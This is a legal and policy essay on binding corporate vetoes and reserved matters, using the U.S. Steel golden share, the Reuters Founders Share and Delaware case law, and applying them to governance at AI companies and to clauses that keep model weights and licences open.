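The American government acquired a long list of vetoes in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. President Trump made his approval conditional on a national security agreement, which the law firm Weil notes is not public, and on a single share of Class G preferred stock. According to press reports that another firm, Cravath, summarises, the government cannot sell the share and draws no economic benefit from it. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025), a hostile commentary, reproduces the consent clause from the certificate that U.S. Steel filed at the time. Without written consent, the company may not:

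- change its certificate, except as the security agreement contemplates;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or reincorporate outside the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay its promised capital investment;
- close, idle or sell the Granite City plant before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, apart from "Temporary Idling" and events beyond its control;
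- depart from the government's recommendations on trade actions;
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- let its average spot price over any six months fall below 85% of a market index;
- accept direct financial assistance from the Japanese government, with exceptions for commercial loans and research;
- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
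- materially change its sourcing of raw materials and steel in the United States, unless the change is meant to benefit the company or its customers.

Some of these items pass the four tests easily. Moving the headquarters is rare, visible and hard to undo, and the expiry dates on plant closures stop a promise made in 2025 from binding the company forever. The price floor does badly, because a company can breach a six-month average without anyone deciding to. It may also add little. An analyst at S&P Global (2025) pointed out that U.S. Steel's contracts already limited discounting, and spot sales made up only 24% of sales in one main segment and 44% in another. The item on trade actions is a veto in form only, because if the company needs consent to ignore a recommendation, the government can give it instructions.

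A dispute over the Granite City plant in southern Illinois tested the list within three months. In September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told the company that Trump would use the golden share, according to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). US Steel had reversed its decision by 20 September. In a statement quoted by Transport Topics (2025), the White House claimed that the administration had blocked the plan "with the threat" of the president invoking his authority.

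The company's chief executive, David Burritt, later gave a different account in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, saying that the president had not vetoed the decision but accepting that closing a plant would need approval. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"* reports that when a reporter asked in June 2026 whether the government had exercised the share, Lutnick answered "a little bit", then indicated that it had not needed to. These accounts are consistent if the company withdrew its plan before anyone formally refused consent. The company might have argued that the plan was a temporary idling, or that a plant without slabs was not idle at all, but it apparently never tested either argument.

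It's hard to say how much of this was due to the share. Burritt called the president's tariffs a "game changer" for the company, and a steelmaker that depends on tariffs has good reason to please the White House whatever its certificate contains. The share also doesn't explain the company's later decision to restart a blast furnace at the plant. U. S. Steel (2025) announced that decision in December and attributed it to customer demand.

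The veto has also become a factor in bargaining between other parties. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint from Bloomberg Law, describes pay talks in which the steelworkers' union started with some job protection it would normally have had to negotiate for. The academics interviewed expected the union to gain leverage from a veto it doesn't hold. They also expected the company to be slower to agree to higher wages, because it can no longer adjust its investments freely. The union worried most that work would move to non-union plants, which the share does not prevent.

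The choice of approver was as unusual as the list. Spotlight PA (2025) found that the clause requires the consent of Donald J. Trump by name, or of his designee, while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House maintained that the share belonged to whoever was president, contrary to the clause's wording. In November 2025, Trump delegated the consent powers to a Commerce Department official, William Kimmitt, and appointed another, David Shapiro, as a director (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). A drafter can avoid tying a company's constitution to one individual by naming an office instead of a person.

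### The Founders Share at Reuters

The news agency Reuters has had a much shorter list since 1984. Most of the public account comes from the approver itself, the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018), which has reason to present the arrangement favorably. In 1941, when the agency's owners wanted to bring in more newspaper proprietors as shareholders, they agreed on a set of Trust Principles that required Reuters to remain independent and free from bias, and never to pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". When the owners decided to list the shares in 1984, they created a separate company to hold a single Founders Share. That company's directors, known as the Trustees, could veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution and enforce a 15% ceiling on any one shareholding. A shareholder that exceeded the ceiling would lose its votes until the Reuters board had sold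 the excess.

For more than twenty years, the Trustees refused every request to relax the ceiling. In 2007 the Canadian group Thomson offered to buy Reuters, in a deal that would give Thomson's controlling shareholder, the Thomson family's investment company Woodbridge, a majority of the combined business. The Trustees agreed, although on a plain reading of the principles they should have refused. Woodbridge first promised to use its votes in support of the principles and not to transfer its shares, without the Trustees' consent, to anyone who had not made the same promise. In return, the Trustees made it an "Approved Person", which suspends the Founders Share's extra votes against it as long as its holding stays above 35%. In October 2016, Thomson Reuters put the holding at about 61%.

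The Trustees seem to have made a fair exchange rather than given away the thing they existed to protect. They gave up a rule about ownership for enforceable promises about conduct and secured the agency's finances, all of which served the same purpose as the veto. By contrast, an investor who withholds consent to a licence until it gets a server contract is using its veto for an unrelated benefit. But the case does show that an approver can relax a founding principle as well as defend it, and that a company's founders may not like the terms.

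The Trustees struck another bargain in 2018, when Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business to funds managed by Blackstone, a private equity firm. The Baron's *Trust Principles* (2018) reported before the sale that the Founders Share Company had agreed to two changes in the principles if the sale went through. In exchange, it obtained a longer list of decisions that require its consent. Thomson Reuters now needs that consent to sell the news business, to make any material acquisition or disposal within it, or to change the 30-year news contract with the data business in a way that would reduce the annual fee Reuters receives. Unlike the old ceiling, which protected the news agency against a hostile buyer of shares, these items protect it against its own parent.

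Even the longer list contains only rare events, which suits a body of 14 to 18 eminent people who need to meet only twice a year. The Trustees do not approve the editor-in-chief, but the company must give them the chance to consult its board before it appoints or removes one. The company doesn't choose the Trustees, though its board has two representatives on the committee that nominates them. The committee also includes two judges of the European Court of Human Rights, representatives of three national press associations, and Trustees.

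### Who should approve

A foundation can employ staff, hold shares and go to court, and its directors owe its charitable purpose legal duties that a state attorney general can enforce. But a foundation can easily lose its independence, as the overlap between OpenAI's two boards shows. A foundation that funds its grants from company shares also has a financial reason to approve a sale that its purpose requires it to refuse, because it gains when the share price rises.

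A purpose trust, such as Anthropic's, does not need a financial stake in the company. That makes it a better judge of a lucrative merger, but it usually has few staff and depends on the company for information. Its deed must also specify who can sue the trustees, since it has no beneficiaries to do so.

Investors read contracts closely, answer quickly and can pay for advice, so they are good approvers of debt and new shares. They are poor approvers of decisions about the mission, because they profit from many of the transactions the list is meant to stop. Woodbridge is a partial exception, because it agreed by contract to vote for the principles, and the Trustees check how it intends to vote on each shareholders' resolution.

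Employees know more about the company than any outsider, so they would notice a neglected safety test or an unannounced exclusive deal. This would fix the weakest point of many reserved matters, which is detecting breaches. But employees answer to the managers whose decisions they would be approving, many own stock, and they lose their vote when they change jobs. They are probably more useful for reporting breaches than for approving decisions. An elected staff council could have the right to refer a suspected breach to the foundation, which would then decide.

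Governments have the strongest means of enforcement and often don't need a share. Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports* (2026) says that OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Days earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals. A golden share would add power over corporate decisions that public law doesn't normally reach, such as a change of mission. But a government's aims change with elections. It also buys AI for its armed forces, and it cannot independently approve a military contract with itself.

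Not all proposals for public ownership of AI companies include such a power. According to the same report, OpenAI suggested that leading American developers put 5% of their equity into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays dividends to residents. That would spread the profits without giving anyone a veto. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further, giving the government half the stock with voting rights and equal representation on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Half the votes can block any resolution that needs a majority, so the government would have a veto over every shareholder decision without a list of reserved matters.

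### The arithmetic of voting rules

If the approver has several members, founders need to set a voting rule. When *n* members are in office and approval takes *k* votes, *n* − *k* + 1 members can block a decision. With five trustees and a simple majority, approval takes three votes, and three trustees can block. Under a four-fifths rule, approval takes four votes, and two trustees can block.

How much vacancies change these numbers depends on whether the rule counts trustees in office or all five seats. Each cell below gives the number of votes needed to approve, followed by the number needed to block.

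| Trustees in office | Majority of those in office | Majority of all five seats | Four-fifths of those in office | Four-fifths of all five seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | Approval impossible |
| 2 | 2 / 1 | Approval impossible | 2 / 1 | Approval impossible |

If five trustees decide by a four-fifths vote, one resignation gives each remaining trustee a veto. Two resignations make approval impossible if the rule counts seats, even for a merger that would save the company from bankruptcy. If the rule counts only trustees in office, two remaining trustees could approve a sale that the founders expected at least three people to support. A rule that requires a majority of votes cast at a meeting is looser still, because with a quorum of three, two of the five trustees can approve a sale while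 the others are away. A sensible compromise is to require a majority of trustees in office and at least three votes, set a deadline for filling vacancies, and have someone outside the company fill them if the trustees do not.

Two approvers can vote separately or together. Suppose Tarn's Foundation has five directors and a staff council has five members. In a joint vote that needs six of the ten, five opponents can block a proposal. If each body has its own veto and decides by majority, three opponents on the same body can block it. Separate vetoes stop everything that a joint vote would stop, since any five opponents must include at least three from one body, and also some proposals that a joint vote would pass by seven to three. A joint vote also favours the larger body. If the council had eleven members, approval would take nine of sixteen votes, and the council could outvote a unanimous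 Foundation.

Giving two bodies separate vetoes reduces bad approvals but increases bad refusals. If each body mistakenly approves 20% of harmful deals and refuses 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve a harmful deal only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but at least one will refuse a good deal 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Many founders would accept that trade-off for selling the company or rewriting its mission, but probably not for a licence change. If the same people sit on both bodies, or both bodies rely on one briefing from the company's managers, their mistakes will not be independent, and the rate of harmful approvals will stay close to 20%.

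## Making the list binding

Once founders have a short list and a suitable approver, they must choose a document for the list. That choice mostly determines the approver's remedies if the company later ignores the list or a majority of stockholders wants to delete it. The table compares the six usual places under Delaware law.

| Where the list stands | Who can change it | Who can sue | What a court can do |
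|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and a stockholder majority, plus the approver's class if the change harms its rights | The approver, and often other stockholders | Forbid the act beforehand or set it aside afterwards |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and usually the board alone | Stockholders | The same, unless the board has already changed the bylaw |
| Stockholders' agreement | The parties | The parties | Forbid the act or award damages; undoing a completed sale is harder |
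| Contract with a foundation | The company and the foundation | The foundation | The same as for a stockholders' agreement |
| Settlement with a regulator | The company and the regulator | The regulator | Order the company to comply, as far as the terms allow |
| Public pledge | The company | Usually nobody | Usually nothing, unless a statute attaches penalties |

Damages are a better remedy for investors than for foundations. If a company borrows too much in breach of an investor's veto, an accountant can estimate how much value the shares have lost. If Tarn sold its newest model without asking the Tarn Foundation, the Foundation might lose no money, and a court could then award little in damages. The Foundation would need an injunction, a court order forbidding the sale, before the sale closed. Drafters therefore often have the company agree in advance that damages would be an inadequate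 remedy. A judge can still disagree, but the company will find it awkward to argue that damages are enough.

The choice of document also affects what outsiders can check. A certificate is a public filing, so a buyer's lawyers will read it and ask for proof of approval before their client pays. They cannot do this with a private contract they have never seen. The SSC's approval right at OpenAI comes from such a contract, and Not For Private Gain reports that the company has disclosed nothing about the right, including whether it still exists.

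A regulator usually has more bargaining power before a transaction than after it. The campaign counts twenty concessions that the two attorneys general obtained while OpenAI needed them not to object. The Attorney General would now have to show a breach to enforce the California memorandum, although one clause helps by letting the office hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

A public pledge depends on the company's concern for its reputation unless a statute gives it legal force. California's SB 53 gives legal force to the safety frameworks that large AI developers must publish. OpenAI issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply, and breaking it exposes the company to penalties. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework goes further by committing the company to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research.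 The newer document omits that commitment and largely concerns models released to outside users. Not For Private Gain cites this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to the older promises. Ordinary legal caution might also explain the omission, since the risk of penalties gives a company good reason to promise less.

### The Moelis case

A stockholders' agreement gave Ken Moelis the right to veto eighteen kinds of decision at his investment bank, and a stockholder sued over those rights. Many investors would want some of these vetoes, such as those over a merger, an issue of preferred stock or more than $20 million of new debt. Others covered ordinary management, including the annual budget, dividends, the appointment of senior officers, the settlement of material lawsuits and a change of tax year.

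In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, held many of the founder's rights invalid under section 141(a), as Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains. That section lets a certificate restrict the board, but Moelis had put his restrictions in an agreement. The judge, J. Travis Laster, retraced the reasoning two years later in a similar dispute, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026). The court had asked whether the agreement removed "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment, a test from a 1956 case. It considered the eighteen items together and concluded that "the Board is not really a board", without deciding whether a shorter list would have survived. Laster then struck down similar provisions at two other companies.

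The Delaware legislature responded the same year with section 122(18), which permits such promises to stockholders despite section 141(a). The company must receive something in return, and its board sets the minimum. A court will not enforce a promise that conflicts with the company's certificate, or one that would be unlawful if the certificate contained it. The new section did not apply to pending lawsuits.

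Section 122(18) covers promises to stockholders, so a foundation, union or ministry that owns no stock cannot rely on it. Founders can solve this by issuing the approver one share.

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling without deciding whether the eighteen rights were valid. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains that the stockholder had sued nearly ten years after the company signed the agreement. The court applied laches, which bars claims brought after an unreasonable delay, and did not rule on the substance of section 122(18). In May it also relied on laches to reverse Laster's decision about another company, BRP Group.

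Old agreements may therefore survive because nobody challenged them in time, and new ones can rely on section 122(18), but a list in the certificate needs neither protection. Laster reads the Supreme Court's decision as allowing any of the eighteen items in a certificate, however long or detailed the list. He also thinks a certificate can require approval before the board considers a merger or an amendment, although the statute has the board act first. However, he was interpreting a reversal of his own ruling, in a case where both sides wanted the settlement approved, and the Supreme Court's decision concerned an agreement rather than a certificate. Founders who can choose should still put the list in the certificate and attach the vetoes to a class of stock.

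Some terms fit a contract better than a certificate. Laster doubts that the rights attached to stock can include a duty on the company to act, such as by supplying the approver with staff. A certificate can impose such duties in a separate article, but they often need the detail and occasional revision that a contract allows.

### Void and voidable acts

The Supreme Court could apply laches in *Moelis* only because it decided that the agreement was, at worst, voidable. A void act has no legal effect from the start. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that nobody can ratify a void act and that equitable defences such as laches cannot save it. A voidable act stays in effect until a court annuls it, and the company can defend it by showing that the challenger waited too long or accepted the act.

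To have an act declared void under the court's test, a challenger must show that the company had no lawful way to achieve the same result. Moelis could have put the eighteen items in its certificate, so its agreement wasn't void.

The test could also weaken the remedy for ignoring a reserved matter. Suppose Tarn's managers complete the $2 billion sale without asking the Foundation. The sale would have been lawful if the Foundation had agreed, which suggests that it is voidable rather than void. For similar reasons, Laster thinks three well-known decisions that treated improperly issued stock or voting rights as void would now come out differently. But the Supreme Court also described void acts as including those "specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter", so a court might still treat Tarn's sale as void. The Foundation should not count on that, because if it knows of the sale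 and does nothing for a year while the buyer builds products on the model, a court could well leave the sale alone.

Stating in the document that any unapproved act "shall be void" gives an approver limited protection. In a 2018 case about a limited liability company, the Delaware Supreme Court read similar words to mean that such an act could never be cured, but the legislature has since changed the law to allow a cure. An approver gains more from having the right to see a deal before the company signs it and enough money to go to court the same week.

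### Entrenchment

A majority that can delete the list can get around it after a short delay. Suppose Tarn's founders had written the Foundation's veto into the certificate but never issued the Foundation a share. The directors and investors could vote to remove the clause on Monday and sell the model on Tuesday, because a body without stock has no class vote. A second clause forbidding changes to the veto without the Foundation's approval would only require one more vote, since the investors could delete that clause first and then the veto.

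The clause that protects the list must therefore also cover its own amendment or repeal. Tarn could promise not to amend or repeal the article, "including this sentence", or adopt anything inconsistent with it, without the Foundation's prior written approval. The Foundation's special share adds a second barrier because it carries the statutory class vote. Section 242 also provides that if a certificate requires a larger vote than the statute does, only the same larger vote can remove that requirement.

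Mergers need separate wording because Delaware courts judge each legal route by its own rules, even when two routes lead to the same result. Laster's opinion gives two examples. In 1936 the state's highest court refused to let a company cancel its preferred stockholders' unpaid dividends by amending its certificate, but four years later it allowed a company to cancel such dividends through a merger. A merger could also remove a veto over amendments unless the veto covers changes "by merger or otherwise".

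Approval rights can also expire under their own terms. When Goosehead, an insurance business, went public in 2018, its founders kept a long list of vetoes for as long as they held at least 10% of its common stock. They later sold their majority but kept the vetoes because they stayed above 10%. This condition suits founders who want to sell gradually, but it would suit the Tarn Foundation badly. If the Foundation ever held ordinary stock and sold it to fund grants, it could lose its veto. Tying the veto to one share that the Foundation may not sell avoids this.

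No Delaware certificate can be completely unamendable. The state can change the statute, which forms part of every certificate, and the approver can always consent to an amendment. But Laster accepts that a company can, in practice, make its certificate unamendable without one particular stockholder's consent. Founders who do this need to name a successor to that stockholder. If the Tarn Foundation dissolved without one, Tarn might have nobody to ask for consent to correct an obvious mistake.

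### The English approach

In an English company, shareholders can normally change the articles of association (the counterpart of the certificate) by a special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes. Section 22 of the Companies Act 2006 allows the articles to entrench particular provisions by setting stricter conditions for changing them, such as the consent of a named foundation. All the members acting together can still change an entrenched provision, as can a court or another authority with power to alter the articles.

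English courts are less willing to enforce promises by the company itself. In *Russell v Northern Bank* (1992), the shareholders of a Northern Irish brickmaker had agreed with each other and with the company that it would issue no new capital without the written consent of every party. The House of Lords held that the company's own promise was unenforceable because a company cannot bind itself to give up a statutory power. Shareholders may agree how to vote, however, so their promises to each other were valid, and each was personally bound not to vote for new capital without the others' consent.

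Delaware's section 122(18) now lets a company make roughly the promise that the Lords refused to enforce. English founders can get a similar result by giving the approver a special class of share, because the company ordinarily cannot vary the rights of that class unless its holders agree. The founders can also add a shareholders' agreement, but later buyers of shares are not party to it unless they sign, so it should require every seller to obtain the buyer's signature.

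### Who can enforce a public purpose

Unlike a general promise to benefit humanity, a list of reserved matters identifies its enforcer, because the approver can complain if the company doesn't ask for approval. In practice, three kinds of enforcer might act on such a list.

An attorney general can act for the public over charitable assets. The office has investigators, can issue subpoenas, and does not need a personal stake to sue. But it has other priorities, and the official who negotiated a settlement may lose the next election. Its power over charities does not extend to a for-profit company's ordinary decisions, so at OpenAI the office acts through the Foundation and the promises in the memorandum.

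Stockholders of a PBC can sue if they meet the threshold in section 367, which at a private company is 2% of the shares. That can be prohibitively expensive. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% is worth $200 billion, the company is worth roughly $770 billion, and 2% would cost about $15 billion. The Foundation easily meets this threshold, but nearly all its directors also sit on the board they would be suing. If a company is listed, a holding worth $2 million is enough. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, which many funds and some individuals could own. Even so, section 365 would make most stockholder suits hard to win.

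Donors and founders often care most but have the weakest legal position. Someone who gives money to a charity usually has no further say in how it is spent, unless the gift created a trust or the donor kept a written right to enforce its terms. The most prominent recent test was Elon Musk's 2024 suit against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk had given $38 million to the young nonprofit. According to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he sought $150 billion in damages, Sam Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

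On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists the resulting cut-off dates for the three counts as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury found that any harm to Musk came before those dates. Musk testified that he understood the extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI argued that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner.

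The court therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promise. The verdict also did not settle whether a donor in Musk's position can enforce such a promise. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the defence also argued that his donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. The judge had let the claims go to trial, but because they were dismissed as too late, the case gives future donors little to rely on.

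Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested the appeal might be hard to win. In late July, International Business Times Australia still described this appeal as one Musk had vowed to bring. It reported that an appeal was under way in a separate trade secrets case brought by his company xAI.

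Musk and the Moelis stockholder both lost because they sued too late, and it is hard to know when to sue over a gradual change. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and restructured it six years later. A donor who sues at the first step will be told that the charity still controls everything, but by the last step the time limit may have passed. The University of Western Australia commentary *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to police nonprofit governance. A reserved matter makes it easier to know when to sue, because a sale or amendment without approval gives the approver a definite event and date.

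### Whether an approver may refuse

Some lawyers object that an approver cannot refuse freely if it owes duties to the other shareholders. Suppose Tarn's investors would make a large profit from the $2 billion sale, and the Foundation refuses it because hospitals might lose access. The investors might sue, arguing that the Foundation now controls the decision and must make it in their interests.

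Stockholders usually owe no fiduciary duties when they vote. A controlling stockholder does owe them when it uses its control, but in *Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright* (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court held that even a majority stockholder has no duty to sell its shares merely because the sale would profit the minority. A foundation that refuses to let the company sell a model is in a similar position, since its refusal leaves things as they were.

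The stockholder in Moelis took the objection further, arguing that if a certificate transfers part of the board's authority to someone else, the board's fiduciary duties must go with it. The argument has respectable support, including a 1970 article by Ernest Folk, the professor who led the 1967 revision of Delaware's corporate statute. The Supreme Court did not adopt it, and Laster reads the decision as an implicit rejection. That makes a successful claim less likely, but an express holding would protect approvers better. The OpenAI Foundation is more exposed than a body with a few vetoes, because it also appoints the whole board and looks much more like a controller. Founders can reduce the risk by stating in the certificate that the approver may refuse for any reason connected with its own purpose and owes the other stockholders no duty in doing so.

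The objection is strongest against directors whom the approver appoints. Those directors have fiduciary duties, so the Tarn Foundation could not simply instruct them to vote against the sale. It should refuse as a stockholder, in a written decision by its own board.

The company's directors have duties too, and may claim that these require them to act without approval. Goosehead's founders conceded this point in a settlement that Laster approved in June 2026. A stockholder had challenged their vetoes after the company made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer and its shares fell by more than 21% in a day. The settlement includes a fiduciary out, a clause that lets the board take any listed action without consent if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require it. The board must normally give the founders notice and a hearing first, and they can ask a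 court to decide whether its conclusion was reasonable. If Tarn's certificate had such a clause, the directors could sell the model over the Foundation's refusal, and the Foundation would have to sue to prove that their duties had not required the sale.

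## Wording restrictions on closing technology and changing licences

A veto in the certificate covers only what its words describe, and openness is hard to describe because a company can close its technology over several years, through decisions that each look minor, and sometimes by doing nothing. A sale of the company, by contrast, happens once, in a signed agreement with a closing date.

### What counts as closing

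Suppose Tarn has published the weights of its first four models for anyone to use, and its certificate forbids it to "close its technology" without the Foundation's approval. Managers who want more revenue have at least six ways to get it while still claiming that Tarn is open.

| Form of closing | What Tarn might do | What the clause needs |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the next model | Sell access to its fifth model online and never publish the weights | A definition that covers future models |
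| Taking down published weights | Delete the files of its fourth model from public sites | A period during which the files must stay available |
| Narrowing the licence | Publish the fifth model on terms that exclude competitors | A named licence to compare new terms with |
| Delaying release | Publish each model two years after it goes on sale | A deadline in days |
| Moving features to a paid service | Publish the basic model but keep its tool for reading medical scans for subscribers | A list of the components that Tarn must publish |
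| Degrading the open version | Publish a smaller or compressed model under the same name | A test that compares it with the version customers use |

Withholding and delay are especially hard to control with a veto, because a veto can only stop a company from acting, and here the harm comes from inaction. If the Foundation refuses to approve Tarn's decision not to publish a model's weights, the weights still stay private. A drafter can get around this by attaching the veto to something the company wants to do. For example, Tarn might need approval to keep selling access to any model whose weights it has not published within 180 days of launch. This gives the Foundation a clear deadline to monitor and the power to stop sales if Tarn misses it.

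### What an open licence already protects

The public keeps some access even without a veto. The Apache License 2.0, a common choice for open models, describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. If Tarn published its fourth model under that licence, anyone with a copy could keep using, changing and sharing it after Tarn had deleted its own files. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License offers the same protection to users who keep to its conditions.

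Other licences are less clear. The MIT licence and Meta's Llama licences do not contain the word "irrevocable", although the Llama licences allow Meta to end the permission only in certain cases, such as a breach by the user. A company would probably struggle to withdraw a permission that thousands of people had relied on, but American courts have said little about this. Drafters can avoid the question by requiring an expressly irrevocable licence. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a training process sets the numbers rather than a human author. If it does not, people who hold a copy may not need permission, and Tarn could enforce its restrictions only against those who had agreed to them.

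Even the strongest open licence would not require Tarn to keep the files online or publish anything else, and Tarn could release its fifth model on any terms it liked. An irrevocable licence does not help someone who never downloaded a copy, so a careful clause would require Tarn to deposit each published model with a public archive.

Future versions matter more for AI models than for most software. When a company closes a program, outsiders can fork it, which means developing the last open version themselves. Volunteers can improve code a little at a time, but to build a successor to an old model they would usually have to train a new one, which at the frontier costs far more than they can raise. An irrevocable licence therefore protects a model's users for less time than it protects a program's users.

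### Three software companies that changed their licences

Forks had a good deal of influence in the software industry's disputes over closing open-source software. HashiCorp, Elastic and Redis each built a business on popular open-source software, then restricted it, largely because other companies were selling it as a service.

HashiCorp makes Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers. In August 2023 the company moved future versions from an open-source licence to the Business Source License, which lets people read and use the code but not offer a competing product with it. Each version becomes open source after four years. Developers continued the last open version as OpenTofu, and HashiCorp did not reverse its decision.

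Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, promised in 2018 never to change the licence of its Apache-licensed code. In January 2021 it announced that new versions would come under more restrictive licences. Old versions remained under the Apache licence, so Elastic could argue that the change applied only to future versions. Amazon responded with a fork, OpenSearch. In August 2024 Elastic added an open-source option, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share the changes.

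Redis, whose database many websites use for fast storage, had also said in 2018 that its core would keep a permissive licence. It dropped that licence in March 2024. Amazon, Google and others backed a fork called Valkey, and in May 2025 Redis added the AGPL as an option.

Elastic took more than three and a half years to make this partial return, and Redis took a little over one. The forks probably influenced both companies. The return was only partial because the AGPL puts more conditions on users than the original licences did, and nothing stops either company from changing its licence again. Elastic should not have needed anyone's consent to add the AGPL, so a reserved matter should cover only changes that take permissions away.

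### OpenAI's promise to open source "when applicable"

Article THIRD of the OpenAI nonprofit's December 2015 certificate of incorporation said that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI included the certificate in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's charity regulator.

The words "when applicable" don't specify a condition for release. They could mean once a system is finished, once it is safe, or once no competitor could exploit it, and the article has no rule for who decides. In the same sentence, "will seek to" requires only an attempt, and "technology" without "all" could mean a single program.

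A lawyer could use this wording to defend almost everything OpenAI later did. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, citing the risk of misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an online service. In 2025 it published the weights of two models under the Apache licence while keeping its best models closed.

Nobody outside the corporation had to approve changes to the certificate either. The certificate said that the corporation had no members, but the bylaws made the directors its members and gave them the vote on changes to the certificate. The same people could propose and approve an amendment. The 2017 form lists three directors (Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Christopher Clark), so two votes would probably have been enough. Article FIFTH irrevocably dedicated the corporation's property to the purposes in Article THIRD. A charity regulator could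 enforce that, but would still have had to prove that a release was "applicable". Musk's later suit failed because he brought it too late, so no court decided what the founders had promised.

The founders had a reasonable motive for being vague. In 2015 nobody knew what the technology would do, and an absolute duty to publish might have forced OpenAI to release something dangerous. But they could have kept the flexibility to withhold it by naming someone outside the board to decide when the exception applied.

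Meta made no comparable promise in its certificate. From 2023 it let people download its Llama models under licences it wrote itself. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and the licences for some later models excluded companies based in the European Union. In April 2026 Meta followed Llama 4 with Muse Spark and kept the weights private. No outsider had to approve the change. People who had built on Llama kept their copies but had no claim to its successor. Meta has since published the weights of a different model, so it could have kept Muse Spark's weights private without breaking a promise to "continue releasing open models".

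### Nvidia's promise about Hugging Face

Access to open models also depends on the sites that distribute them. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models, so its owner could make a model much harder to find without changing its licence. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a commentary by the Italian technology firm noze, recommends separately judging a model's licence, the openness of its code and the neutrality of its distribution channel.

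In its announcement, Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform, support models "from every model builder", and let developers choose their own clouds and chips. It added that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face". According to Artificial Studio's *Nvidia bought Hugging Face and promised not to touch it. In writing* (2026), a blog post by an AI software vendor, Nvidia also made a commitment in its 8-K, the notice that listed American companies file about major events. It reportedly promised to keep the platform open in line with Hugging Face's existing practices, to let people upload and download the models and datasets they choose, and to support other chipmakers.

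The filing seems to be the better text, because critics can compare future conduct with "existing practices". A misleading statement in a securities filing can also expose a company to claims from regulators and investors, but it gives Hugging Face's users no right to sue. Even a promise in the merger agreement might not help them much, because once the deal closes, Nvidia will own the company to which it made the promise.

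Nvidia's post does not cover the order of search results, the models the site recommends, or which computing provider runs a model when the user has not chosen one. Nvidia could put its own models at the top of every list and send requests to its own hardware by default, and still not "require" anyone to use its chips. Critics worry about this sort of influence. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* asks whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its products, and quotes a Forrester analyst who expects it to learn which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before this is reported in the news. The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026) proposes judging the promise by whether models and tools for competing chips stay as easy to publish and find as they are now.

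Nvidia could turn that test into a binding term by promising not to rank models by the hardware they run on. An auditor could then upload two copies of the same model, one with instructions for Nvidia's chips and one with instructions for a rival's, and compare where the site lists them. noze adds checks any programmer could make, such as whether software that downloads from Hugging Face by default can still be set to use a copy of the site hosted elsewhere.

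The promise also looked fragile when Jensen Huang, who wrote the post, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported concern that his successor might not share his enthusiasm for open models. The board reinstated Huang eleven days later.

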